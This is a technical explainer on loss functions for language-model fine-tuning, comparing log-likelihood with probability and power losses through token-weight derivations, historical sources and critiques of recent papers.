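# Replacing log-likelihood with probability and its powers as the loss in language model fine-tuning

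## What fine-tuning minimises, and why the standard loss was questioned

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model, called the base model, on example prompts and responses. Each example response is called a demonstration, and training pushes the model towards reproducing it. Developers use SFT to make a model answer questions rather than merely continue text, to set the format of its answers, or to teach it to write out long chains of reasoning. Like other training by gradient descent, SFT minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on the data. The loss in SFT has almost always been the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the demonstration. Since 2025 a growing number of researchers have questioned whether the logarithm is the right choice, and have tried the plain probability, powers of it, and functions in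 between.

### How a demonstration gets its score

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a real-valued score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one token's logit lowers the probabilities of all the others.

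When a model generates text, it picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. In training, the model instead receives the prompt and the demonstration's own tokens up to each position, regardless of what it would have generated. This is called teacher forcing. The loss at each position depends only on the token probability, p, which is the probability the model gives to the demonstration's next token. Teacher forcing is efficient because one pass through the network scores every position of a demonstration. Its well-known drawback is that, in use, the model has to continue its own text, including mistakes it never encountered in training. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, called "exposure bias", among the limits of plain SFT, along with overfitting and weak generalisation.

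The log-likelihood loss (NLL, for negative log-likelihood) adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Many texts call this quantity the cross-entropy loss. Some implementations divide it by the number of tokens, which changes only the scale for a single demonstration.

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 5, and the demonstration reads "Summing gives 12". Each word is one token, and the base model gives these tokens the following (invented) probabilities.

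| Demonstrated token | Token probability p | −log p | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | 0.01 | 4.61 | 85% |
| gives | 0.50 | 0.69 | 13% |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2% |

The total is 5.40. The product of the three probabilities, 0.0045, is the probability that the model would write the whole demonstration from scratch, and its negative logarithm is also 5.40. The sum over tokens equals the score of the complete response because the logarithm turns products into sums. The plain probabilities add up to 1.41, which does not determine the probability of the whole response.

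The table also shows that the odd opening word accounts for 85% of the loss, although a dozen other openings would have worked just as well, while the token that carries the answer accounts for 2%. Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling a token's probability always lowers it by 0.69, whether p goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.45 to 0.90. The loss also grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a demonstrated token is never too unlikely to affect training.

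### The classical case for the logarithm

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects four arguments from statistics and learning theory that made log-likelihood the default loss long before language models existed. The oldest is maximum likelihood. Minimising the summed −log p means choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, and under standard conditions these estimates converge on the true parameters as the data grow. In information theory, if q is the distribution that produced the data, the expected loss equals the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the model's distribution, Σ q log(q/p). Reducing the expected loss therefore reduces this divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

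One argument for keeping the logarithm is that it encourages honest probabilities. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper if the forecaster's expected reward is highest only when she reports the probabilities she actually holds. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If a certain token follows a certain context 60% of the time, the expected log-likelihood loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.60. Other rules are also strictly proper, including the quadratic score that weather forecasters use, but that score needs the probabilities of all the outcomes, whereas the SFT loss uses only the probability of the token that occurred. For rules with this restriction, Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo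 that, under regularity conditions, the logarithm is the only proper choice, apart from a scaling factor and a term that the forecast cannot affect. They add that the plain probability is intuitively appealing but not proper, because it rewards a forecaster for exaggerating the outcomes she already considers most likely. Reversing its sign gives the linear-probability loss, minus p, that researchers now propose for fine-tuning. This loss gives up the guarantee of honest probabilities, so it needs some other benefit to justify its use.

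The last argument for the log-likelihood loss is that it is a tractable substitute for the error rate, which is how often the top-ranked label is wrong. Users of a classifier usually care more about the error rate than about the probabilities, but gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. The error rate stays constant under small changes to the parameters and jumps when the top-ranked label changes, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The log-likelihood loss is smooth and convex in the logits, and minimising it also brings the error rate down to the lowest attainable level if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data.

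Li and colleagues object that all four arguments assume training from scratch on simple classification tasks. This is not quite accurate about the theorems, since none of them mentions where the parameters start. They describe the optimum that a flexible model reaches with ample data. That optimum is what matters for a model trained from scratch, which has only the data to learn from, but a fine-tuning run usually stops far short of it. Li and colleagues' own mathematics runs make a single pass over 67,000 problems, and the result of such a short run depends heavily on the starting parameters and on which tokens the loss pushed hardest during training.

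The assumption of clean labels is more obvious. In each of the arguments, the goal is to match the distribution that produced the data. If 5% of the labels in some context are wrong, a model that matches this distribution gives the wrong labels 5% of the probability. This does no harm in a classifier that outputs only its top-ranked label, but it is a much bigger problem in a language model that samples a thousand tokens, with a 5% chance of copying an error at each.

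### What is different about fine-tuning

Pretraining gives the base model a prior, meaning a set of expectations about text. In an untrained network, a low token probability carries no information, because every token starts out unlikely. In a pretrained model, it can mean that the demonstration contains something the model has yet to learn, that it contains a mistake, or merely that its author chose an unusual word. Yu and colleagues argue that methods that reweight tokens by probability or loss alone have trouble telling a hard step of reasoning from a noisy token. The log-likelihood loss cannot make the distinction either, and it pushes the model strongly towards every unlikely token.

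Demonstrations have also become long. Yu and colleagues describe the target in SFT on reasoning as an extended written rationale followed by a final answer. Li and colleagues cut off their mathematics demonstrations at 3,072 tokens and allowed up to 8,192 in one version of their medical data. Evaluators often grade only the answer. If the rationale is 3,000 tokens long and the answer is 10, about 0.3% of the terms in the loss come from the answer.

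Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Li and colleagues suspect that making a pretrained model reproduce every token verbatim can hinder generalisation. Yu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the long rationale, writing that training on it forces the model to learn the structure of the problem instead of surface correlations. Neither claim is an experimental result, but the survey cites several studies in which models fine-tuned without the rationale performed or generalised much worse. Training on the ungraded tokens therefore clearly has some benefit, though it may still be better for a loss to treat some of them differently from others.

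### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The immediate motive for revisiting the loss came from comparison with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for instance because an automatic check finds the final answer correct. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and then changed the rules of the task. One task was a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Under the new rules, RL raised the success rate of the text version of the model from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT instead lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that switched from compass directions to "left" and "right", RL raised accuracy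 per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT instead lowered it to 1.3%. They also found SFT useful as preparation for RL, because it stabilised the format of the model's output.

The title's slogan has been applied more broadly than results from these two tasks can support. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that later comparisons varied widely in their conditions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes many of the reported failures to restricted training data and explicitly says the maximum-likelihood objective is not to blame. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, kept the log-likelihood loss and changed only the data. RL had learned from eight responses per problem, while SFT saw one. When they increased the SFT set from about 15,000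 responses to about 138,000 to match RL, SFT on mathematics transferred to other kinds of reasoning about as well as RL did, and with the best mixture of sources it transferred better.

In that experiment, nine-tenths of the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the recipe depends on the method it competes with. Some 98,000 of the responses in the matched set ended in a wrong answer, yet including them helped, possibly because they still contained correct intermediate steps. Wrong answers in the data are evidently not always noise that the loss should suppress. Together, the replies make it doubtful that the logarithm explains the gap between SFT and RL, but they do not show that log-likelihood is the best choice of loss.

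Two works responded to the general dissatisfaction by questioning the loss itself. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, released in August 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wu, Zhou and colleagues ask, "can SFT itself be fundamentally improved?" They consider the case where a developer has only good demonstrations, with no reward to optimise and no bad examples for contrast, which rules out RL and its hybrids. Their proposal, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's log-likelihood loss by the token's own probability.

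Li and colleagues followed in October 2025, with publication at ICML, another such conference, in 2026. On their poster there, they ask, "What is the right loss function for supervised fine-tuning?" In the paper, they place −log p and −p in one family of functions of the token probability and ask the more conditional question of when each member suits the model and the task. Wu and colleagues were looking for a general repair to SFT, whereas Li and colleagues allow from the outset that the logarithm may be right for one pairing of model and task and wrong for another.

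## The family of losses and the push each gives a token

The family in which Li and colleagues place −log p and −p has one adjustable number, α, which is greater than zero. For a demonstrated token with probability p, the loss is

L_α(p) = (1 − p^α)/α

and the total loss is the sum over all the tokens of the demonstration. At α = 1 the formula gives 1 − p, the linear-probability loss. Some authors write −p instead, which makes no difference to training because a constant has no gradient. If the model drew one token at random from its distribution at each position, 1 − p would be its chance of missing the demonstrated token, so the summed loss is the expected number of misses. For a larger whole number α, p^α is the chance that α independent draws all hit the demonstrated token. At α = 10 the loss therefore falls noticeably only for tokens that the model would produce nearly every time.

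At α = 0 the formula reads 0/0, but it has a limit. Since p^α = e^(α log p), the exponential series gives

p^α = 1 + α log p + ½(α log p)² + …

Subtracting this from 1 and dividing by α gives −log p − ½α(log p)² − …, and every term after the first vanishes as α goes to zero. The log-likelihood loss is therefore the family's limit, and we can write it as α = 0.

The losses differ most for unlikely tokens. For any α above zero, the loss is at most 1/α, whereas −log p has no upper limit. A token with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 under log-likelihood, 3.69 at α = 0.1, 0.99 at α = 1 and 0.10 at α = 10. Near p = 1 all the losses have almost the same slope, because the derivative of L_α is −p^(α−1), which equals −1 at p = 1 for every α.

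### From the loss to the logits

Training affects p only through the logits, so comparing the losses requires their gradients on the logits.

Let z_i be the logit of token i, p_i its probability, and y the demonstrated token, so that p = p_y. The softmax function gives p_i = e^(z_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Raising the demonstrated token's own logit increases both the numerator of p and the sum Z, while raising any other logit increases only Z. By the quotient rule,

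∂p/∂z_y = p(1 − p), and ∂p/∂z_i = −p·p_i for every other token i.

The chain rule multiplies these by the derivative of the loss, −p^(α−1):

∂L_α/∂z_y = −p^α(1 − p), and ∂L_α/∂z_i = p^α·p_i for every other token i.

If the logits were free parameters, one gradient descent step with learning rate η would raise the demonstrated token's logit by η·p^α(1 − p) and lower every other logit by η·p^α·p_i. The total reduction equals the rise because the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p. The quantity p^α(1 − p) is the token weight. For any other decreasing loss f(p), the same derivation gives a token weight of −f′(p)·p(1 − p).

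The lemma that Li and colleagues published has the sign reversed. Their proof correctly reaches f′(p)·p multiplied by a bracket that is positive for the demonstrated token, but then replaces f′(p) with −f′(p) without flipping the bracket's sign. Taken literally, their formula implies that gradient descent lowers the logit of the token the model is supposed to learn. The sign mistake doesn't affect their comparison of token weights, which concerns only the size of the push. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient with the correct sign and describe the weight as the product of an error, 1 − p, and a gate, p^α. Under log-likelihood the gate is always 1, so the weight equals the error.

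For example, suppose the demonstration continues "So long and thanks for" with "that", the least likely word in the four-word vocabulary from the previous section. Under log-likelihood, a step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.92 to the logit of "that" and subtracts 0.44, 0.33 and 0.15 from those of "all", "the" and "your", which raises the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.24. Under the linear-probability loss, all four logit changes are about twelve times smaller, and the probability rises only to 0.09.

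In this example the two losses change the logits in the same proportions and differ only in the size of the step. This is true of any single token, because the loss affects its gradient only through one multiplying factor. The choice of loss can change the direction of training only when the gradients of many tokens add up, as they do in every batch. How the total weight is divided among the tokens matters much more than a reduction common to all of them, because Li and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient and so largely cancels a uniform change of scale.

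### How α changes the division

This table gives the token weight, p^α(1 − p), for four members of the family.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (log-likelihood) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.099 |
| α = 1 (linear probability) | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| α = 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

The weight p^α(1 − p) peaks where its derivative is zero, at p = α/(1 + α). This is about 0.09 for α = 0.1, 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.91 for α = 10. Under log-likelihood, the weight grows as p falls and approaches 1 as p approaches zero, so the push on a logit is bounded even though the loss is not. In the demonstration "Summing gives 12", whose tokens had probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90, the odd opening word "Summing" accounted for 85% of the log-likelihood loss but receives only 62% of the token weight.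 Under the linear-probability loss, "Summing" receives 3% of the weight, "gives" 71% and "12" 26%.

The numbers in each column of the table decrease from top to bottom. Because p^α is never more than 1, no loss in the family pushes any token harder than log-likelihood does. The linear-probability loss gives likely tokens a larger share of the total push, but the total is smaller, and even a token at p = 0.9 gets slightly less weight than it does under log-likelihood.

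If 80% of the tokens in a batch have p = 0.95 and the other 20% have p = 0.1, the mean is 0.78, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured for their base models on mathematics. Per hundred tokens, the likely group contributes 80 × 0.05 = 4 units of weight under log-likelihood and the unlikely group contributes 20 × 0.9 = 18, or 82% of the total. Under the linear-probability loss, these contributions fall to 3.8 and 1.8, so the unlikely tokens supply 32%. At α = 10 they supply less than a billionth of the total. Small values of α change little from log-likelihood, and at α = 0.1 the unlikely tokens still supply 78%. The two groups contribute equally at α ≈ 0.67.

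The effect of α on any pair of tokens follows from dividing one weight by the other. For tokens a and b, the ratio is

(p_a/p_b)^α × (1 − p_a)/(1 − p_b)

If token a is twice as likely as token b, raising α by 1 doubles the weight of a relative to b. A higher α therefore moves weight from less likely tokens to more likely ones in any batch.

### Convex and concave losses

A proposition by Li and colleagues relates the position of the peak to the shape of the loss curve, for any loss f(p) that is twice differentiable and strictly decreasing between 0 and 1. If f is concave, so its curve gets steeper as p rises, the token weight can peak only at p = ½ or above. If f is convex, so its curve flattens as p rises, the weight can peak only at p = ½ or below.

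The token weight is the steepness of the loss curve, −f′(p), times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) rises until p = ½ and then falls. If the loss is concave, its steepness never decreases as p rises, so the weight increases below ½ and cannot peak there. If the loss is convex, its steepness never increases, so the weight falls above ½. In the power family, the second derivative of the loss is (1 − α)p^(α−2), so the loss is convex for α below 1 and concave for α above 1. The linear-probability loss is a straight line, which is both convex and concave, so its weight peaks at exactly ½.

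Li and colleagues use this contrast to sort the losses into two kinds. They call a loss prior-leaning if most of its weight falls on tokens with p above some threshold τ, and prior-averse if most of it falls below. They treat concave losses such as α = 10 as clear examples of prior-leaning losses, and log-likelihood as the main example of a prior-averse one. They do not fix a value for τ and say it may depend on the task.

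The choice of τ matters more than this suggests. Suppose the tokens are spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1. Log-likelihood then has most of its weight below τ only if τ is greater than about 0.29, and the linear-probability loss has most of its weight above τ only if τ is less than 0.5. Both losses therefore fit the labels Li and colleagues give them only if τ is between these values. With real data, the division also depends on the tokens. If nearly all of them have p = 0.01, every loss puts most of its weight on unlikely tokens. It is safer to use the terms to compare losses. The ratio above shows that a loss with a higher α is more prior-leaning than one with a lower α for any set of tokens, whatever the threshold.

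### Other losses placed by their weights

The formula −f′(p)·p(1 − p) applies to any loss that depends only on p, so we can also use it to compare losses outside the power family with those in it. The last column of this table shows the unlikely tokens' share of the total weight in the batch described above.

| Loss | Token weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Unlikely tokens' share |
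|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | (1 − p)²(1 − p − 2p log p) | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 99.9% |
| Huber-style, δ = 0.5 | p(1 − p)/2 up to p = 0.5, then p(1 − p)² | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.009 | 83% |
| Linear probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 32% |
| log(1 − p) | p | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3% |
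| Log-likelihood, p ≥ 0.2 only | 1 − p, or 0 below 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0% |

A thresholded loss skips every token whose probability lies outside a chosen range and leaves the weights of the other tokens unchanged. In their main mathematics runs, Li and colleagues applied log-likelihood only to tokens with p of at least 0.2. Under this loss, a token at 0.2 gets a harder push than any more likely token, as it does under ordinary log-likelihood, but a token at 0.19 gets none. Experiments can therefore use thresholding to test whether very unlikely tokens make log-likelihood do badly, without changing the relative weights of the remaining tokens.

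The loss log(1 − p) gives a token a weight of p, where log-likelihood gives it 1 − p, so adding the two losses would give every token a weight of exactly 1. Of the losses in the table, only log(1 − p) has a push that doesn't fade as p approaches 1. Its push is strongest there, and the loss falls without limit. Li and colleagues included it in an experiment on thresholds as an extreme case of emphasis on likely tokens.

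Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers introduced it in 2017 for object detection, a task in which easy background examples vastly outnumber the objects of interest. It multiplies the log-likelihood loss by (1 − p)^γ, with γ greater than zero, so that easy examples contribute less. Differentiating gives a token weight of

(1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γp log p)

Li and colleagues call focal loss more prior-averse than log-likelihood. They argue that the extra term, −γp log p, is large when p is small, so the weight of an unlikely token "can substantially exceed" its weight under log-likelihood. The formula is right, but the explanation is mostly wrong. As p approaches zero, p shrinks faster than |log p| grows, so the extra term also approaches zero. At γ = 2, a common setting, the term is only 0.09 at p = 0.01, where the focal weight is 1.06 and the log-likelihood weight is 0.99.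 The focal weight exceeds the log-likelihood weight by at most about 22%, near p = 0.1, and is smaller above p ≈ 0.3.

Their conclusion still holds for most comparisons, but for a different reason. Unlikely tokens dominate because likely ones contribute almost nothing. Focal loss reduces the weight from 0.10 to 0.003 at p = 0.9, and from 0.05 to below 0.0004 at p = 0.95. But if two tokens are both very unlikely, say with probabilities 0.001 and 0.1, focal loss shifts some weight towards the more likely one.

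Li and colleagues' Huber-style loss adapts a standard tool of robust regression, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones only linearly. With 1 − p as the error, the loss is (1 − p)²/2 for errors up to a threshold δ and δ(1 − p − δ/2) beyond it. They classify this loss as prior-leaning because it gives very little weight to unlikely tokens. But at δ = 0.5 its weight is 20 times smaller than under log-likelihood at p = 0.1 and 21 times smaller at p = 0.95, so the unlikely tokens in the example batch supply nearly the same share as under log-likelihood, 83% instead of 82%. The loss is also convex, so by their proposition its weight peaks at p = ½ or below. A small enough δ removes most of the difference from the linear-probability loss. At δ = 0.05, for example, the unlikely tokens' share falls to 32%. For larger δ, Li and colleagues' other description of the loss, that it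 concentrates on moderately confident tokens, fits better.

### Where the formula came from

The power family is older than its use in language models. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the same formula, with q in place of α, to limit the damage from wrong labels in training image classifiers. They derived it from the Box–Cox transformation, a standard way of rescaling data in statistics, and they credit Ferrari and Yang with an earlier generalisation of maximum likelihood based on the same expression. Li and colleagues do not cite this work, but Wang, Liu and colleagues state that the formulas match.

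Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between log-likelihood and the mean absolute error. For a softmax classifier, the mean absolute error equals 2 − 2p, twice the linear-probability loss. There were theoretical reasons to expect it to be robust, but they found that it trained poorly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network trained with it reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while the network trained with log-likelihood reached 39.92% after seven. They therefore recommended values of q between 0 and 1, and they define the loss only up to q = 1. Li and colleagues go up to α = 10, well into the concave range.

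The token weight may explain the poor training. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, where the linear-probability loss has a weight of 0.0099. An image whose correct class has reached 0.5 receives 25 times that weight, so training concentrates on images the network has already begun to learn. A pretrained language model starts with much better predictions on familiar material, so the CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence against using the linear-probability loss in fine-tuning. The result is more relevant to tasks where the base model's predictions are about as poor as an untrained network's.

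Zhang and Sabuncu's own explanation was that the linear loss "treats every sample equally" and so does not concentrate on difficult examples. Wang, Hua and Kodirov (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, measured the gradient on the logits and rejected this description. They found that the loss emphasises uncertain examples, as the peak of p(1 − p) at ½ implies, and attributed its resistance to wrong labels to this emphasis. The two accounts differ because they measure the weighting at different points. The linear loss multiplies the gradient of every example's p by the same constant, but that gradient is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, so the push on the logits is far from equal. Similarly, Wang, Liu and colleagues can correctly say that log-likelihood weights tokens uniformly, since their gate is constant, while Li and colleagues, who describe a different quantity, correctly say that it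 overemphasises unlikely ones.

Zhang and Sabuncu's 2018 paper also contains a forerunner of the thresholded loss. In its truncated version, every example with p at or below a cut-off k has the same loss as an example at k, so its gradient is zero. Zhang and Sabuncu used k = 0.5. This constant is neater than Li and colleagues' choice, which sets the loss of a skipped token to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, a token at 0.19 then has a loss of 0 and a token at 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, so the total loss can fall when a token becomes less likely. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, because the gradient on each side ignores it, but it could mislead anyone monitoring the loss during training. Zhang and Sabuncu also warned that a cut-off discards most of the data at the start of training, when few predictions are confident. This is less of a problem when the model starts with a strong prior.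 In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs, 73% to 81% of the demonstrated tokens had a probability above 0.55 before fine-tuning began.

A second line of descent leads to physics. In 1988 Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalised entropy for systems that standard statistical mechanics describes badly, such as those with long-range interactions. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, review its later uses in machine learning, which include losses that are robust to outliers. The theory replaces the ordinary logarithm with the q-logarithm,

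ln_q(x) = (x^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q)

which becomes the ordinary logarithm as q approaches 1. Setting q = 1 − α and reversing the sign turns it into (1 − p^α)/α. The letter q is a trap for anyone who reads both literatures. In Zhang and Sabuncu's notation, q = 1 gives the linear-probability loss, while in Tsallis's notation it gives log-likelihood. The only value for which the two notations agree is ½. There the loss is 2(1 − √p), which Wang, Liu and colleagues identify as proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here the model's prediction and a distribution with all its probability on the demonstrated token.

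Wang, Liu and colleagues also claim, as a theorem, that the lowest expected value of L_α equals the Tsallis entropy of order 1 + α and that the model reaches it by predicting the true distribution. This cannot be right for the loss they define in the main text, because the linear-probability loss (α = 1) is not proper. Suppose one token is correct 60% of the time and another 40%. At α = 1, predicting the true distribution gives an expected loss of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, which is the Tsallis entropy of order 2, but putting all the probability on the more common token gives only 0.40. The proof in their appendix works because it uses a different scoring rule, which adds a term, absent from the power family, that contains the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary.

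## What each loss teaches when several continuations are acceptable

The linear-probability loss is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to the more common of two tokens. This is one case of a rule that covers the whole power family. The rule gives the probabilities a model would reach with unlimited data, enough training and enough flexibility to represent any distribution.

### Where training would end with unlimited data

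In one fixed context, let q_i be the fraction of cases in which token i comes next in the data, and p_i the probability the model gives it. The expected loss is

Σ q_i(1 − p_i^α)/α

Minimising it means maximising Σ q_i·p_i^α, with the p_i adding up to 1.

For α between 0 and 1, this sum is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has a single maximum. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another must bring no gain, so q_i·p_i^(α−1) has the same value for every token. Solving for p_i gives

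p_i ∝ q_i^(1/(1−α))

As α goes to 0, the exponent goes to 1, and the model's probabilities approach the token frequencies in the data. At α = 1, the sum becomes Σ q_i·p_i, a weighted average of the frequencies, which is largest when the most common token has all the probability. For α above 1, p_i^α is smaller than p_i unless p_i is 0 or 1, so spreading the probability only lowers the sum, and the most common token again gets all the probability.

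This table gives the resulting probability of the commoner of two tokens, for a clear majority and for a near tie.

| Loss | Exponent on q | True frequency 0.60 | True frequency 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (α = 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| α = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| α = 0.9 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| α = 1 or more | none | 1 | 1 |

The near tie is the more worrying case for open-ended writing. If a dozen opening words are all acceptable and one is slightly more common than the others, the linear-probability loss is lowest when the model always uses that word.

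A sampling temperature t also rescales probabilities after raising them to a power, in this case 1/t, so low temperatures favour likely tokens. The optimum for a given α is therefore the log-likelihood optimum sampled at temperature 1 − α, and the linear-probability optimum corresponds to temperature zero, where the decoder always picks the most likely token. In this idealised limit, adjusting the decoding temperature can achieve the same result as changing α, which is one reason to check the temperature behind any reported gain. Any lasting advantage of a power loss must come from finite data or from the path that training takes.

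For α above 1, gradient descent may not reach the optimum. With two tokens and free logits, it raises the probability of token 1 only if q₁·p₁^(α−1) is greater than q₂·p₂^(α−1). When the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 2, a model that starts with less than 0.4 on the more common token moves away from it. At α = 10 this happens below 0.49, so training mostly reinforces whichever token the model already preferred. The linear-probability loss always moves the model in the right direction, though sometimes very slowly. With log-likelihood restricted to tokens with p of at least 0.2, the result also depends on the starting probabilities. The model reaches 0.6 and 0.4 if both tokens start above the threshold, but if the more common token starts at 0.1, the loss never raises its probability and the model ends up producing only the rarer one.

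### The term that restores honest probabilities

Log-likelihood is strictly proper because the marginal gain from raising the model's probability p_i for token i is q_i/p_i, where q_i is the token's true probability, and this gain is 1 for every token when p_i = q_i. Under a power loss, the marginal gain at the same point is q_i^α, which is larger for more common tokens. Shifting probability from a rare token to a common one therefore lowers the loss, so training moves the model away from the true distribution.

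The scoring rule in Wang and colleagues' appendix prevents this drift. It is equivalent to

(1 + α)·L_α(p) + Σ p_i^(1+α) − 1

where p is the probability of the token that occurred and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum penalises concentration. At a minimum, p_i^(α−1)·(p_i − q_i) must have the same value for every token, so the differences p_i − q_i all have the same sign. They also add up to zero, so each of them must be zero.

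At α = 1 the corrected rule is 1 − 2p + Σ p_i², the quadratic score that weather forecasters use. In the 60/40 case, its expected value is 0.48 for a model that matches the true frequencies and 0.80 for a model that is certain of the more common token. Without the correction, the certain model has the lower expected loss.

With the correction, the push on unlikely tokens would still be much weaker than under log-likelihood. The gradient of the quadratic score with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is 2p(1 + Σ p_i² − 2p), where p is that token's probability. If p = 0.01 and a single rival has the rest, the gradient is about 0.04, against 0.99 under log-likelihood. A developer could therefore, in principle, get probabilities that match the data in the limit while still pushing only weakly on unlikely tokens. The softmax already computes every probability the correction needs. Wang and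 colleagues nevertheless use the quadratic score only in their theory, and train with power losses that lack the correction.

### Matched tokens and correct answers

Li and colleagues write that the linear-probability loss "corresponds to maximizing the expected average prediction accuracy", meaning the expected share of tokens matched under teacher forcing. Their theoretical comparison of the losses uses the same quantity as its risk.

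How well a model matches tokens is a poor guide to how well it solves problems. For example, a problem might have the answer 12 and demonstrations that each consist of a method word and a number. 60% of the demonstrations begin with "Algebra" and 40% with "Counting". All the "Counting" demonstrations end in 12, but two-thirds of the "Algebra" ones contain an error and end in 13, so 60% of all the demonstrations are correct.

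A model at the log-likelihood optimum reproduces these proportions and is right 60% of the time. A model at the linear-probability optimum always writes "Algebra", the more common method, and then 13, the number that most often follows it. This answer is never right, but it matches 1.40 of the two tokens on average, compared with 1.25 for the log-likelihood model.

The example depends on wrong demonstrations. If every demonstration were correct, neither model would give any probability to a continuation absent from the data, so both would always be right and would differ only in the variety of their solutions. Errors can also favour the linear-probability loss when they are a minority in each context. If a wrong token appears 1% of the time at each of 100 positions, a model that reproduces these frequencies gets all 100 tokens right only 37% of the time, while a model that always writes the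 most common token gets them all right every time.

### How much sharpening a short run produces

Fine-tuning data are limited, so a few tokens into a response, most contexts occur only once in the training set. The demonstrated token then has frequency 1 and all others have frequency 0. In these contexts, every loss in the family reaches its minimum at p = 1 for the demonstrated token. The differences in the table matter only because a model makes similar predictions in similar contexts.

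Log-likelihood's guarantee therefore does little to preserve variety when the dataset is small. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies this as a significant limitation of standard SFT, which on small datasets narrows the model to the few responses it has seen and away from other plausible ones.

How long sharpening takes depends heavily on the starting point. In the 60/40 case with free logits and small steps, a model that already has the true frequencies needs a total step length of about 29 under the linear-probability loss to raise the more common token's probability to 0.9. A model that starts with 0.01 on that token needs about 270 to reach 0.5, compared with about 6 under log-likelihood.

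Experiments show the same split. Li and colleagues measured the mean token probability on the training set before and after one pass over the data. On mathematics, where their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 0.80, the linear-probability loss led to a higher mean than log-likelihood. On puzzles that present words in large letters built from keyboard characters, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 0.07, log-likelihood led to the higher mean, even though mean token probability is exactly what the linear-probability loss maximises. The theoretical optimum of that loss is almost no use for predicting the result of a run that stops so far short of it.

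Wang and colleagues plotted the full distribution of token probabilities after training and reached a similar conclusion. On the puzzles, most tokens start out unlikely, and the gradients of the linear-probability loss were too small for the model to learn effectively. On mathematics, it was difficult to increase the proportion of high-probability tokens with log-likelihood, which they attribute to the pressure to fit unlikely ones. Wu and colleagues found that standard SFT raised token probabilities generally, while DFT, whose gradient is that of the linear-probability loss, raised some and lowered others. The share of weakly fitted tokens grew under DFT, which they interpret as a sign of better regularisation. It could equally mean that the model has stopped producing acceptable alternatives, because the probabilities of demonstrated tokens alone don't show whether the model has discarded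 an error or a synonym.

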